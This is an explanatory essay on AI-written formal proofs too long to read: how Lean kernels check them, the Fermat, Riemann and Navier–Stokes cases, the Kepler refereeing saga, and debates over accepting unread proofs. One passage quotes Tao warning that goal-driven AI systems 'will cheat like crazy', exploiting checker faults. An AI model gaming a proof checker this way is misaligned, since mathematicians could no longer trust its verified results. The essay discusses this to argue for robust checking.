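# AI-generated proofs too long for anyone to read: how to check them, what people should do with them, and what understanding is worth

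## What a proof too long to read is, and which ones exist

A mathematical proof is an argument that leads from accepted assumptions to a conclusion, with each step following from what came before. Most proofs are short enough for another mathematician to read and check. A few older ones were too long for that, and in 2026 AI systems began to write proofs so long that nobody seriously proposes to read them. In August, a group of AI agents running on Anthropic's model Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of computer code. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the best-known open problem in mathematics. That proof has 17 million lines, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Both proofs have been checked from end to end, but only by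 computer programs.

### Informal and formal proofs

Mathematicians want a proof to show why a statement is true, as well as that it is true. A good proof does both, and it often contains a method that works on other problems. A referee can only check an ordinary journal article by following its argument, so the referee sees the reasons and methods while confirming the result. A proof that only a machine has checked can establish that a statement is true without helping anyone understand why.

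An informal proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose for expert readers. Its author leaves out routine steps and cites earlier results instead of proving them again. Checking such a proof is slow, and errors get through. In June 1993, Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Several mathematicians had been checking the argument for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, according to Anthropic's announcement of its own proof. Wiles spent a year repairing the gap, partly with his former student Richard Taylor, and published 129 pages in 1995.

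Sometimes the referees never reach a verdict. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the greengrocer's pile of oranges. After four years of work, a panel of twelve referees would say only that it was 99 percent sure that the proof was correct, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka in *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales decided that a machine would have to settle the matter, and the project he began in 2003 took until 2014.

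Hales needed a formal proof, which is written in a fixed logical language so that a program can check every step. For example, the informal proof that the sum of two even numbers is even takes one sentence: if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2(m + n). In Lean, the language of most of the proofs discussed here, the same argument takes three lines.

```
theorem even_add_even (a b m n : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
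    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces four natural numbers and labels the two assumptions `ha` and `hb`. The middle line is the claim. The last line is the proof, an instruction to replace a with 2m in the claim, replace b with 2n, then multiply out the bracket using the rule `Nat.mul_add`. Both sides of the equation are then the same expression, which finishes the proof. The formal version has to name the rule for multiplying out a bracket, which the informal version leaves to the reader, and somebody has to have proved that rule earlier.

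A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write formal proofs and have them checked. Lean is one, and it works in two stages. A large component, the elaborator, translates what the author typed, including any shortcuts, into a minimal and fully explicit logical language. A much smaller component, the kernel, accepts this version only if every step obeys the rules. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who knows nothing about the business and only confirms that the books balance. This division is why people are willing to accept proofs from an unreliable author. The kernel checks only the finished steps, so it doesn't matter how the AI system found them or whether its reasoning along the way was flawed.

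Lean's website promises "absolute correctness" based on this small kernel, which is a little too strong, since a kernel is itself a program and kernels have had faults. Programmers have therefore written other versions of Lean's kernel in several languages to serve as independent checkers. A fault in one is unlikely to turn up in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

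Reports of a check in Lean also mention `sorry` and axioms. `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof, so a complete proof must contain none. Axioms are statements assumed without proof. Nearly all mathematics in Lean rests on the same three axioms, and an author who slipped in a fourth could prove anything that followed from it.

### Why formal proofs grow so long

Routine steps account for part of the length, but citation accounts for more. An informal proof can cite a theorem from 1977 in half a sentence, while a formal proof can use that theorem only if a formal proof of it already exists. For Lean, the main source of such proofs is Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics in which people review every addition. Math, Inc. (2026), a company that builds AI systems for formal mathematics, estimates that Mathlib contains about two million lines from more than 600 contributors since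 2017. It also estimates that the largest single projects by human teams rarely exceed 500,000 lines and can take a decade.

Until recently, formal proofs were rare because they took so much labour to write. In 2005, Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes about one working week. Autoformalization, the translation of informal mathematics into formal proofs by an AI system, has reduced that labour very quickly. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) reports 160,000 lines of formal topology from a standard textbook, most of them produced in two weeks with a subscription of about $100. Math, Inc. produced roughly 200,000 lines for a theorem about packing spheres in higher dimensions. One of the company's researchers told Scientific American that its system produced about 120,000 lines for a companion result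 in 24 dimensions, working only from the research paper.

Machine translation also makes the text longer. The Stacks Project is an online reference work on algebra and geometry of about 7,654 pages. The company AxiomMath turned it into about 16 million lines of Lean, according to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*, which relays a TechCrunch report. That is about 2,100 lines per page, compared with more than 660 for Urban's topology, which has 160,000 lines for at most 241 pages. The ratio depends on the subject, the proof assistant and the habits of the AI system, so a line count is a poor measure of how much mathematics a proof contains.

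### How long the longest proofs are

Very long proofs existed before AI. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) collects several, and most of the older entries in the table use its figures. The page counts assume 50 lines per page for code, and 2,000 one-byte characters per page for the two certificates whose size is known in bytes. The reading times assume ten pages an hour for 2,000 hours a year, or 20,000 pages a year.

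| Proof | Date | Size | Pages | Years to read | Source for the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of finite simple groups | mostly 1955–2004 | journal articles | about 10,000 | 0.5 | Yu and Jia |
| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | 1,936 configurations, plus computer output | no useful figure | – | Yu and Jia |
| Kepler conjecture, formal proof | 2003–2014 | about 500,000 lines | 10,000 | 0.5 | Yu and Jia |
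| Boolean Pythagorean triples | 2016 | 200 terabytes | 100 billion | 5 million | Yu and Jia |
| Schur number five | 2017 | 2 petabytes | 1 trillion | 50 million | Yu and Jia |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, formal proof | August 2026 | 13 million lines | 260,000 | 13 | Anthropic |
| Riemann Hypothesis | November 2026 | 17 million lines | 340,000 | 17 | Lean and Mathlib communities |

By the same convention, a proof of a million pages would have 50 million lines and take 50 years to read, which is longer than most careers. The Riemann proof, at 340,000 pages, is about a third as long. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge himself gave a lower figure, over 250,000 pages. If he meant the code, he was probably counting more lines to the page.

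Thirteen years for one person to read the Fermat proof, or six months for 26 people dividing it among them, is far too low an estimate. At ten pages an hour, Wiles's 129 pages would take 13 hours, but experts needed months. Lines of code also leave out most of the steps that the kernel goes through. Yu and Jia note that the half a million lines of the Kepler proof expand into hundreds of millions of elementary inferences, and they calculate that one person checking a thousand inferences an hour would need centuries.

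Philosophers call a proof surveyable when a competent person can read it through and follow it as a whole. Twenty-six readers who each read a twenty-sixth of the proof might find an error, but none of them would have surveyed it. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, has been close to this situation for decades. Many authors wrote its 10,000 pages, and specialists trust parts they have not checked themselves.

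### Lists of cases and structured arguments

The two largest entries in the table have the simplest ideas behind them. One is the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. This is impossible even for the numbers from 1 to 7,825 alone.

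The proof turns the colouring into a puzzle in true and false values. Each number gets a variable, true for red and false for blue. Each triple gets two conditions, one ruling out three reds and the other ruling out three blues. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions, then splits the puzzle into many cases and derives a contradiction in each. The 200-terabyte file records those contradictions. A file that lets a machine confirm that a statement has been proved, whether or not a person can follow it, is called a certificate. According to Yu and Jia, replaying this one takes about two days on a computing cluster.

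Schur number five is a puzzle of the same type. It asks how many whole numbers, counting up from 1, can be coloured with five colours so that no a, b and a + b all share a colour, and the answer is 160. In both proofs, a person can understand everything except the certificate, which makes up most of the length. The translation into a puzzle takes only a page, but working through one block of the certificate wouldn't help a reader understand the next.

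The proof of the four-colour theorem involves more mathematics before it reaches its list of cases. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that every map must contain at least one of 1,936 configurations. They also showed that none of these can occur in a smallest counterexample, because one could always replace the configuration with something smaller. Together, these two facts rule out any counterexample. Checking the configurations took thousands of hours of computer time, and this was the part of the proof that mathematicians objected to in 1976.

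A long structured argument is different because one can describe its main steps while ignoring nearly all of its text. The Fermat proof has 29,511 theorems, and most are there because a later theorem needs them, but it can be summarised because many have a meaning that a specialist would recognise, and a few are famous. The numbers in a counterexample would define an elliptic curve, a curve given by a certain type of cubic equation, with very odd properties. Barry Mazur's theorem shows that a system of symmetries belonging to this curve does not break into simpler parts. Wiles's argument shows that the curve must correspond to a modular form, a function with a very high degree of symmetry. Kenneth Ribet's theorem then gives another modular form whose level, a whole number that measures its complexity, is 2. No forms of the required kind exist at level 2, so there is no counterexample.

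No comparable summary of the 200-terabyte file exists, because it has no high-level structure to describe. Yu and Jia expect AI-written proofs to be as bad or worse, with long chains of inference that have little visible structure and that nobody can shorten without breaking them. The Fermat proof is only weak evidence against this, because its agents followed a human exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, which supplied the large-scale structure. The Riemann proof is a much better test, because there was no known human proof to copy.

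### How the Fermat proof came about

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds tools for formalization, started the project to see whether Claude could make any progress on Fermat. The early attempts failed. Agents had some success at first, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia laboratory Peng belongs to, adds that they duplicated one another's work. About 7 percent of the final proof, excluding generated boilerplate, comes from those attempts.

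The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform Peng built with colleagues at Columbia. It divides a proof into "cards", each of which contains one theorem statement and links to the statements it depends on. An agent can prove a card by assuming those statements, which other agents can prove at the same time or days later. Once the last unproved card is proved, the results that depend on it are fully proved too. Each card also has a plain-language description so that agents can find and reuse its result.

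Anthropic reports that success followed a switch of platform, but it also describes a new program for running many agents at once. Nobody appears to have tested the two changes separately, so the evidence is weaker than it sounds for the conclusion in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that only the platform changed between failure and success.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes the run day by day. It started in the early hours of August 7, with dozens of agents working in parallel. They had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. They often greatly overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. Before an agent tried to prove a statement,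 others usually checked whether it was true, which avoided a good deal of wasted effort. On the final morning, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that it held in a particular case, but another agent computed that case and found a counterexample. The agents finished the last task at 10 p.m. on August 17, the eleventh day.

People wrote no mathematics during the run, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Peng's guidance consisted of remarks about priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The proof still relies on earlier human work. It builds on Mathlib, and 106 of the proof's files adapt code from two human projects, including Kevin Buzzard's effort at Imperial College London to formalize the same theorem. The run generated about six billion output tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Next Web used the list price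 of a comparable Claude model to estimate the cost at $300,000, but warned that Anthropic's real cost would be different.

A card marked "proved" was valid only if the cards beneath it were valid too. So the next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform, and a day later it built the whole tree as a single Lean project. A clean build takes nearly six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. The team also ran an independent checker, which accepted every declaration.

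The 13 million lines contain a lot of padding. Removing the generated boilerplate leaves about 10.5 million, or 210,000 pages. Asked afterwards to assess the work, Claude reported that about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word, and that one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The published code has no comments and many machine-generated names, and Claude described it as "not readable as mathematics". A good editor could presumably make the proof much shorter, but these figures give no reason to think the result would be short.

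### What OpenAI released on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. They treat a fluid as a continuous substance, with no molecules. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. A flow that doesn't stay smooth develops a singularity, a moment at which the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without limit.

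On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that singularities do occur. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that begins at rest and is acted on by a smooth outside force. A vortex forms and spirals inward, becoming longer and thinner as it speeds up, until the speed becomes infinite at a finite time. The total energy stays finite. The hard part was to make the fluid's own motion cause the breakdown, since an infinite force would do it trivially. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous, but they have to cancel almost exactly to leave a smooth force.

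The official description of the problem contains four statements, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. Under A and B, flows with no outside force stay smooth. Under C and D, flows can break down when a smooth force is present, in unbounded space for C and in a space that repeats periodically for D. OpenAI's system proved C and D. This solves the problem as stated but leaves open whether flows with no outside force stay smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that the result also has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules.

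The method builds on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who constructed singular flows by stacking infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution. When they combined the layers, however, the force was no longer smooth. According to Quanta Magazine, AI supplied the step that fixed this.

OpenAI's researchers began on September 1. They gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, asking some to prove smoothness and others to prove a breakdown. A group of nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents over from other problems, showed them that solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours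 to formalize and verify the proof in Lean. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, more than twenty times as many as the Fermat work, where the agents had a known proof to follow. Other mathematicians had been working on closely related results with AI systems, and a dispute over credit broke out within a day.

The prose version of the proof is 166 pages long, according to the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), which estimates that formalizing it would take people 132,800 hours. The estimate uses an old rule of forty hours per textbook page and assumes that a page of research is twenty times harder. The factor of twenty is a guess, but even without it the rule gives 6,640 hours, or more than three working years, compared with the 17 hours the machine took.

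The Navier–Stokes proof exists both as a paper that specialists can try to read and as formal code that a machine has checked, so it is not too long to read in the way that the Fermat code is. The Riemann proof arrived only as code, in 175,187 Lean files that Alpöge published with a four-page note. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, steering the search at first and falling behind towards the end. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. Their position controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A proof of ordinary length may also exist, as mathematicians are still examining a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic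 mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

### Three questions inside the word "verified"

Newspapers, companies and mathematicians have described all of these results as verified. The word can mean that the proof is correct, that it proves the statement people had in mind, or that somebody understands it, and a proof can meet one of these standards but not another.

A kernel checks a proof's correctness, meaning that every step follows from the axioms. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45 percent of them came with some Lean code. Buzzard reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, that three of the papers without code had been withdrawn by mid-November because of a sign error. A kernel would catch that kind of error. The number of withdrawals may be small only because people had read few of the papers closely by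 then.

A kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what people take the theorem to mean. That match is called statement fidelity, and Quanta Magazine describes checking it as the crucial part of verification that people must still do. It is easy to check for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. For the Riemann Hypothesis, Alpöge used a statement that was already in Mathlib and that experts had vetted. The Navier–Stokes problem needs formal definitions of a smooth flow, a solution and finite energy, and any of these could be wrong. Simple mismatches are common too. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, Buzzard counted 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code and found that for around 38 of them, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to settle a conjecture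 in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves Corollary 5.4 instead. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

Understanding is separate from both. Number theorists have understood Wiles's argument for thirty years. The Next Web reports that Buzzard, in a blog post about Anthropic's formal proof, put the chance that Wiles's proof is correct at 99.9 percent and said that most number theorists would put it at 100. In his view the formal proof "adds nothing" to the mathematics, so nobody loses much by being unable to read it. With the Riemann Hypothesis, there is no earlier argument to understand instead. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". In a statement one day after the proof's release,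 the Lean and Mathlib communities announced "full confidence" in it and looked forward to the work that would explain its ideas.

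## The view that a machine-checked proof should be accepted unread

The Lean and Mathlib communities endorsed the Riemann proof when nobody could have read more than a tiny part of it. Some mathematicians think people should respond this way to any proof that a sound checker has passed. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People should accept a proof to the extent that it is likely to be correct.
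2. A small, well-tested checker is less likely than human referees to pass a wrong proof, particularly a very long one.
3. A proof that such a checker has passed therefore deserves at least as much trust as a refereed proof, even if nobody has read it.

A person still has to read the theorem's statement to confirm that it is the right one, and nobody proposes to skip this. The argument above concludes only that a checker's approval is better evidence than a referee's, which doesn't require machine-checked proofs to be certain. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist who campaigned for computer checking, went further. According to Scientific American's *Voevodsky’s Mathematical Revolution*, he expected that mathematicians would soon refuse to count a theorem as proven until a computer had verified it. The argument does not support such a refusal, because a referee's approval can still be good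 evidence.

Davies (2006), in *Full proof?*, argued that mathematicians have little choice, because more and more proofs will be checkable only by computer. The stronger claim is that computers also check proofs better than people do. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, call a formal proof in their system "more reliable by orders of magnitude" than a peer-reviewed one. The Kepler conjecture is the best test of this claim, because referees and a proof assistant both tried to check a proof of it.

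### How twelve referees tried to check the Kepler proof

Hales and Ferguson begin their proof by cutting space into pieces, chosen to reduce a question about infinitely many balls to one about a single ball and its close neighbours. Any cluster of neighbours that could beat the greengrocer's pile would correspond to a network of points and lines with very restrictive properties. One computer program lists all such networks, and others show that no real arrangement of balls fits any of them.

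The *Annals of Mathematics* invited Hales to submit his proof, which consisted of 250 pages of ordinary argument and more than three gigabytes of code and data. Robert MacPherson, a member of the editorial board, later said the journal had hoped to build confidence in computer-assisted proofs by verifying this one completely. The *Annals* held a conference to launch the effort, and twelve referees started work in 1999. *Welcome to the maths lab* (Thomas, 2004) reports that MacPherson told a Royal Society meeting in 2004, "We failed." Everything the referees checked was as Hales had described, but there was too much to check. MacPherson repeated Ian Stewart's comparison of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to *War and Peace* and Hales's proof to a telephone directory.

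The chief referee, Gábor Fejes Tóth, based his 99 percent verdict on expert judgment, not on a measured error rate. Spot checks are a weak basis for such a figure when a proof has many parts that all have to be right. The current version of the Kepler proof relies on about a thousand inequalities. If exactly one were false, a referee who checked 300 at random would have about a 70 percent chance of missing it. The referees also understood the method, which is presumably why they were so confident, but understanding a method doesn't reveal a mistake in one line of code.

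Hales (2024) writes more bluntly in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the review dragged on until the referees "became exhausted and quit". The *Annals* planned to print a caveat with the paper but left it out, according to *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*. The journal published an abridged version in November 2005, and the full proof appeared in another journal in 2006. The editors also changed their policy so that referees would no longer have to check the computer part of a proof line by line, and would instead look at what the authors had done to prevent errors. Thomas compares this to how scientists treat experiments, where the final test is whether somebody else can repeat the result.

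The leading journal in mathematics accepted a proof that its referees could not fully verify. It's hard to see how an editor who accepts that much uncertainty could reject a machine-checked proof as unreliable, when machine checking is a better method than refereeing.

### What the formal proof added

Hales called his formalization project Flyspeck. He admits that he started it out of frustration and "in an effort to bypass the referees". It took about 20 person-years of work by groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi.

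Most of the proof is in HOL Light, a proof assistant whose kernel has only a few hundred lines of code, including ten rules of inference and three axioms. Theorems are a special type in the underlying programming language, and only the kernel's rules can create them, so mistakes in the rest of the software cannot let a false theorem through. Experts have examined the kernel closely, and there is a formal proof that it works correctly. Users therefore have to check a few hundred lines instead of three gigabytes, and they don't have to check them again for the next theorem.

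A person also has to read the statement, which Hales and his colleagues kept as simple as they could. It concerns balls of radius 1 and a spherical container of radius r. For every packing, there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, the number of ball centres inside the container is at most

πr³/√18 + cr².

The first term is the number of balls that would fill about 74 percent of the space, as in the greengrocer's pile. The second term allows for effects at the edge of the container, which matter less as the container grows. A reader with some undergraduate mathematics can understand this statement without knowing anything about the half a million lines that prove it.

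During the work, the team corrected hundreds of small errors and one more serious one. Hales and colleagues report that the serious error was in the published proof of the "main estimate", the most technically difficult part of the text. The referees had missed it, but Hales repaired it and the theorem still held.

Flyspeck formalized Hales's rewritten proof, not the one the referees had read, so the comparison is imperfect. Hales at one point feared that the new text would reach 1,000 pages. In 2007, Christian Marchal found a better way to divide space, which made the text much shorter but required more computing. Some of the hundreds of small errors may have entered during the rewriting, so the referees did not necessarily miss them all. Hales and his colleagues say that they cannot vouch for the original proof or its code.

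The list of networks in the formal proof was verified in one proof assistant, Isabelle. Hales and his team then translated the resulting statement by hand into another, HOL Light, where the rest of the proof assumes it. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project. A kernel doesn't catch a mistake in copying a statement, though such a mistake is much easier to look for than one in three gigabytes of code and data. Anthropic's team avoided this problem with Fermat by compiling the whole proof as a single Lean project.

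The Kepler case is good evidence that a proof assistant catches errors that referees miss. It is weaker evidence for "orders of magnitude", because that claim requires an error rate for each method, and Hales and his colleagues rely on expert opinion instead. They also make an exception for a user who deliberately attacks the software. That exception was reasonable in 2015, because mathematicians had little reason to attack their own proof assistants. But Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, warns in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that AI systems given a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal". A checker for AI-written proofs therefore has to withstand attempts to exploit its faults, and the Kepler project never tested HOL Light against such attempts.

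AI has also made refereeing less reliable. Tao points out that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, so bad writing was a warning sign. AI systems write fluently whether or not they are right, so a referee reading an AI-written paper loses that clue. This doesn't affect a kernel, which never relied on the quality of the writing. Tao thinks that requiring AI systems to write in a formal language would, in principle, solve most of the problem.

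### Errors that lasted for decades

Voevodsky came to computer checking because of mistakes in his own field, motivic cohomology, which adapts methods for studying shapes to the solutions of polynomial equations. Voevodsky (2014) describes one case in *Univalent Foundations*. Spencer Bloch published a groundbreaking paper in 1986, and Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the proof of Lemma 1.1, on which almost everything in the paper depended. The repair replaced one paragraph with 30 pages of difficult argument. It became public only in 1993, and other mathematicians took many more years to accept it.

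Voevodsky and his collaborators found a way around Bloch's lemma, using a paper Voevodsky had written in 1992–93. Several groups studied this paper in seminars and built on it. In 1999–2000 he gave a series of lectures while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a key lemma in his paper was false. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications, and he published the correction in 2006.

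Another of his errors lasted much longer. In 1989, Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem relating two kinds of mathematical object. In 1998, Carlos Simpson argued that the theorem could not be true, but couldn't say where their proof went wrong. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Other researchers stopped using the theorem, but nobody pressed the two men about it, and Voevodsky believed it until the autumn of 2013.

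Voevodsky blamed the way mathematicians decide what to check. Hardly anyone goes through a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check and looks like other correct arguments. He also told Quanta Magazine (2015) that he feared "an accumulation of mistakes", because any proof that relies on a flawed one shares its flaw.

An advocate of computer checking selected these examples, and they come from an exceptionally abstract part of mathematics. In an exchange recorded in Urban's *formal proofs* (2014), the logician Harvey Friedman said it would be informative to hear what other people in the field thought of these supposedly faulty proofs. Nautilus counts two errors in about 60 papers by Voevodsky, or around 3 percent, but this includes only the errors that somebody found. Formalizing a random sample of published papers and counting the mistakes would give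 a fairer estimate. Autoformalization should make this practical, and Math, Inc.'s system can already detect and correct minor errors in papers, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*.

These stories show that people rarely check proofs thoroughly, not that they are incapable of it, since Deligne's careful attention did lead to the discovery of an error. A proof of 17 million lines would need far more checking than anyone could do.

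### Relying on proofs that no one person understands

Mathematicians already do something similar to accepting an unread proof. Kevin Buzzard told Live Science that there are papers with 20 authors in which each author understands one part and nobody understands the whole. He said that this is "fine" and "just how it works."

The philosopher John Hardwig made a general case for this sort of reliance in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Suppose an expert has evidence for a claim and a layperson does not. The layperson may be unable to gather the evidence, or even to understand it, but can have good reasons to think that the expert has done the necessary work. Hardwig argues that the layperson's belief in the claim is then rational. If it weren't, most of what anyone believes in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

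Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how often a type of particle appeared in collisions. Physicists spent about 50 person-years building and improving the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 relevant events. Many of the authors would not have known how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig says we can conclude either that a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or that the team knows it and no individual member does. He thinks both are better than denying that the experiment produced knowledge.

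These examples differ from the Riemann proof. Each part of Buzzard's 20-author paper has an author who understands it, but no person had worked through most of the Riemann proof when the communities endorsed it. Hardwig himself insists that a chain of trust must end with somebody who has the evidence. His argument shows that a person can reasonably rely on what others understand, but it doesn't directly show that everyone can rely on something nobody understands.

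The best way to close the gap is to treat the checker as an instrument. Hardwig counts as evidence anything that helps to establish that a claim is true, and a successful run of a reliable checker does that. The chain then ends with the people who ran the check and the people who examined the kernel. Their evidence is more like a laboratory measurement than a mathematical insight, but it is easier for other people to repeat than most measurements. Hales and his colleagues invite readers to check the main part of the Kepler proof, which takes about forty minutes on one processor with the recorded version, whereas repeating the physics experiment would have cost millions of dollars.

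Mathematicians have also begun to accept one another's work in this way. In the Polymath projects, which began in 2009, dozens of people worked on a problem in blog comments, and a moderator had to check every contribution by hand. In November 2023, Tao started a project to formalize a theorem that he had just proved with three colleagues. He split the proof into lemmas of about five lines and invited volunteers to claim them. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* reports that Lean checked the results, so Tao did not have to. Students and strangers could contribute without first earning anyone's trust. But four people already understood the whole argument, so nobody was relying on Lean alone to establish that the theorem was true.

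### Questioning an expert

One objection to accepting unread proofs is that critics can't question a certificate as they can an expert. On this view, trust in an expert is never completely blind, because one can ask questions like the one that exposed the gap in Wiles's first proof.

This loss is smaller than it appears for someone outside the field. Hardwig points out that a layperson can raise an objection but has to let the expert decide whether it is good. The right questions might expose a few obvious frauds. Beyond that, laypeople can only ask whether the expert is biased or dishonest, or ask other experts. With a formal proof, they can also ask programmers who have no stake in the theorem to run separate checkers on it.

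Specialists can find mistakes by questioning an author, but a kernel is more thorough because it checks every step, not just the ones that look suspicious to a reviewer. Questioning also depends on how honestly and carefully the author responds. Simpson had what amounted to a disproof of the theorem by Voevodsky and Kapranov, and Voevodsky still took 15 years to accept that he was wrong. If he and Kapranov had tried to formalize their argument, they would have got stuck at the faulty step and found the mistake themselves.

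An expert can also answer questions beyond whether each step follows, such as whether the theorem needs one of its assumptions, whether the method would work on a similar problem, or whether a definition captures the intended idea. Only the question about the definition affects whether people should believe the result, and answering it requires reading the statement closely. The other two are about understanding. The objection is therefore a good reason to read the statement before accepting it, but a much weaker reason to read the proof.

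### What acceptance amounts to

Critics also object that a checked proof establishes only that a statement is true. Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, imagined an AI system that proposes, tests and verifies a proof that nobody can follow. "You've proved something," he told Live Science, but he wondered what the point would be.

Many people who favour machine checking would agree with most of this. Buzzard, one of its best-known advocates, has said as much about the formal proof of Fermat. Voevodsky described the benefit to himself modestly, saying that when he did mathematics with a proof assistant, he no longer had to worry all the time about mistakes or about how to convince others that he was right. Neither claimed that a proof's passing a kernel's check explains anything.

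The disagreement is partly about what a proof is. The mathematician Velleman (2005) observed that if a proof is just an arrangement of symbols that obeys the rules of logic, then a computer-checked proof is as much a proof as any other. But people also read proofs to become convinced, and normally the argument itself convinces them, whereas someone who accepts the Riemann proof because a kernel passed it has been convinced by a fact about a computer program.

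Accepting a proof can mean believing the theorem and using it in later work. The argument from reliability is strong for that purpose. Mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they haven't read, and the Kepler case suggests that a good checker is more reliable than tired referees. Accepting a proof can also mean treating the problem as finished, so that nobody needs to look for another proof. Reliability alone cannot justify that, because people may want more from a proof than assurance that the theorem is true.

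## The view that acceptance should wait for understanding

Some mathematicians and philosophers think that passing a kernel's check is not enough, and they make two claims. The strong claim is that an argument nobody can survey is not a proof, however many programs have accepted it. The weaker claim is that it may be a proof, but mathematicians should not call the question settled until someone can explain why the theorem is true. Someone who makes only the weaker claim can believe the Riemann Hypothesis because of a 17-million-line Lean proof and still consider the problem unfinished.

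The strong claim comes from the arguments over the four-colour theorem in the late 1970s. Recent critics of AI-written proofs, such as the mathematicians David Bessis and Alexander Gamburd, make the weaker claim.

### Tymoczko's argument that the meaning of "proof" had changed

The computer scientist Richard Lipton was at Yale when Haken came to lecture on the new proof in front of a full room. Lipton (2009), in *The Four Color Theorem*, remembers a wonderful talk about a proof that no human can check, because an essential part of it is a computer's work. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko drew a general conclusion from this in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979). His argument runs roughly as follows:

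1. A proof, in the traditional sense, is an argument that a mathematician can survey, and so come to know the conclusion by reasoning alone.
2. Nobody can survey the whole four-colour argument, because a computer did the work of showing that the listed configurations cannot occur in a smallest counterexample.
3. Mathematicians believe this part because they believe that the computer ran a suitable program correctly. Their evidence for that is empirical, since it comes from experience with machines and programs.
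4. The argument therefore rests partly on an experiment, and is not a proof in the traditional sense.
5. Mathematicians accept the theorem anyway, so they have changed what they mean by "proof".

Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon. At first they check Simon's proofs. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for them to check, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in their arguments. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although he granted that people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

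He did not want mathematicians to give up the four-colour theorem. He thought that accepting it meant changing the concept of proof, as the mathematician Michael Harris reports in *Knowledge Collapse* (2026), an essay for Boston Review. The strong claim follows only for someone who accepts the first four steps but refuses to change that concept.

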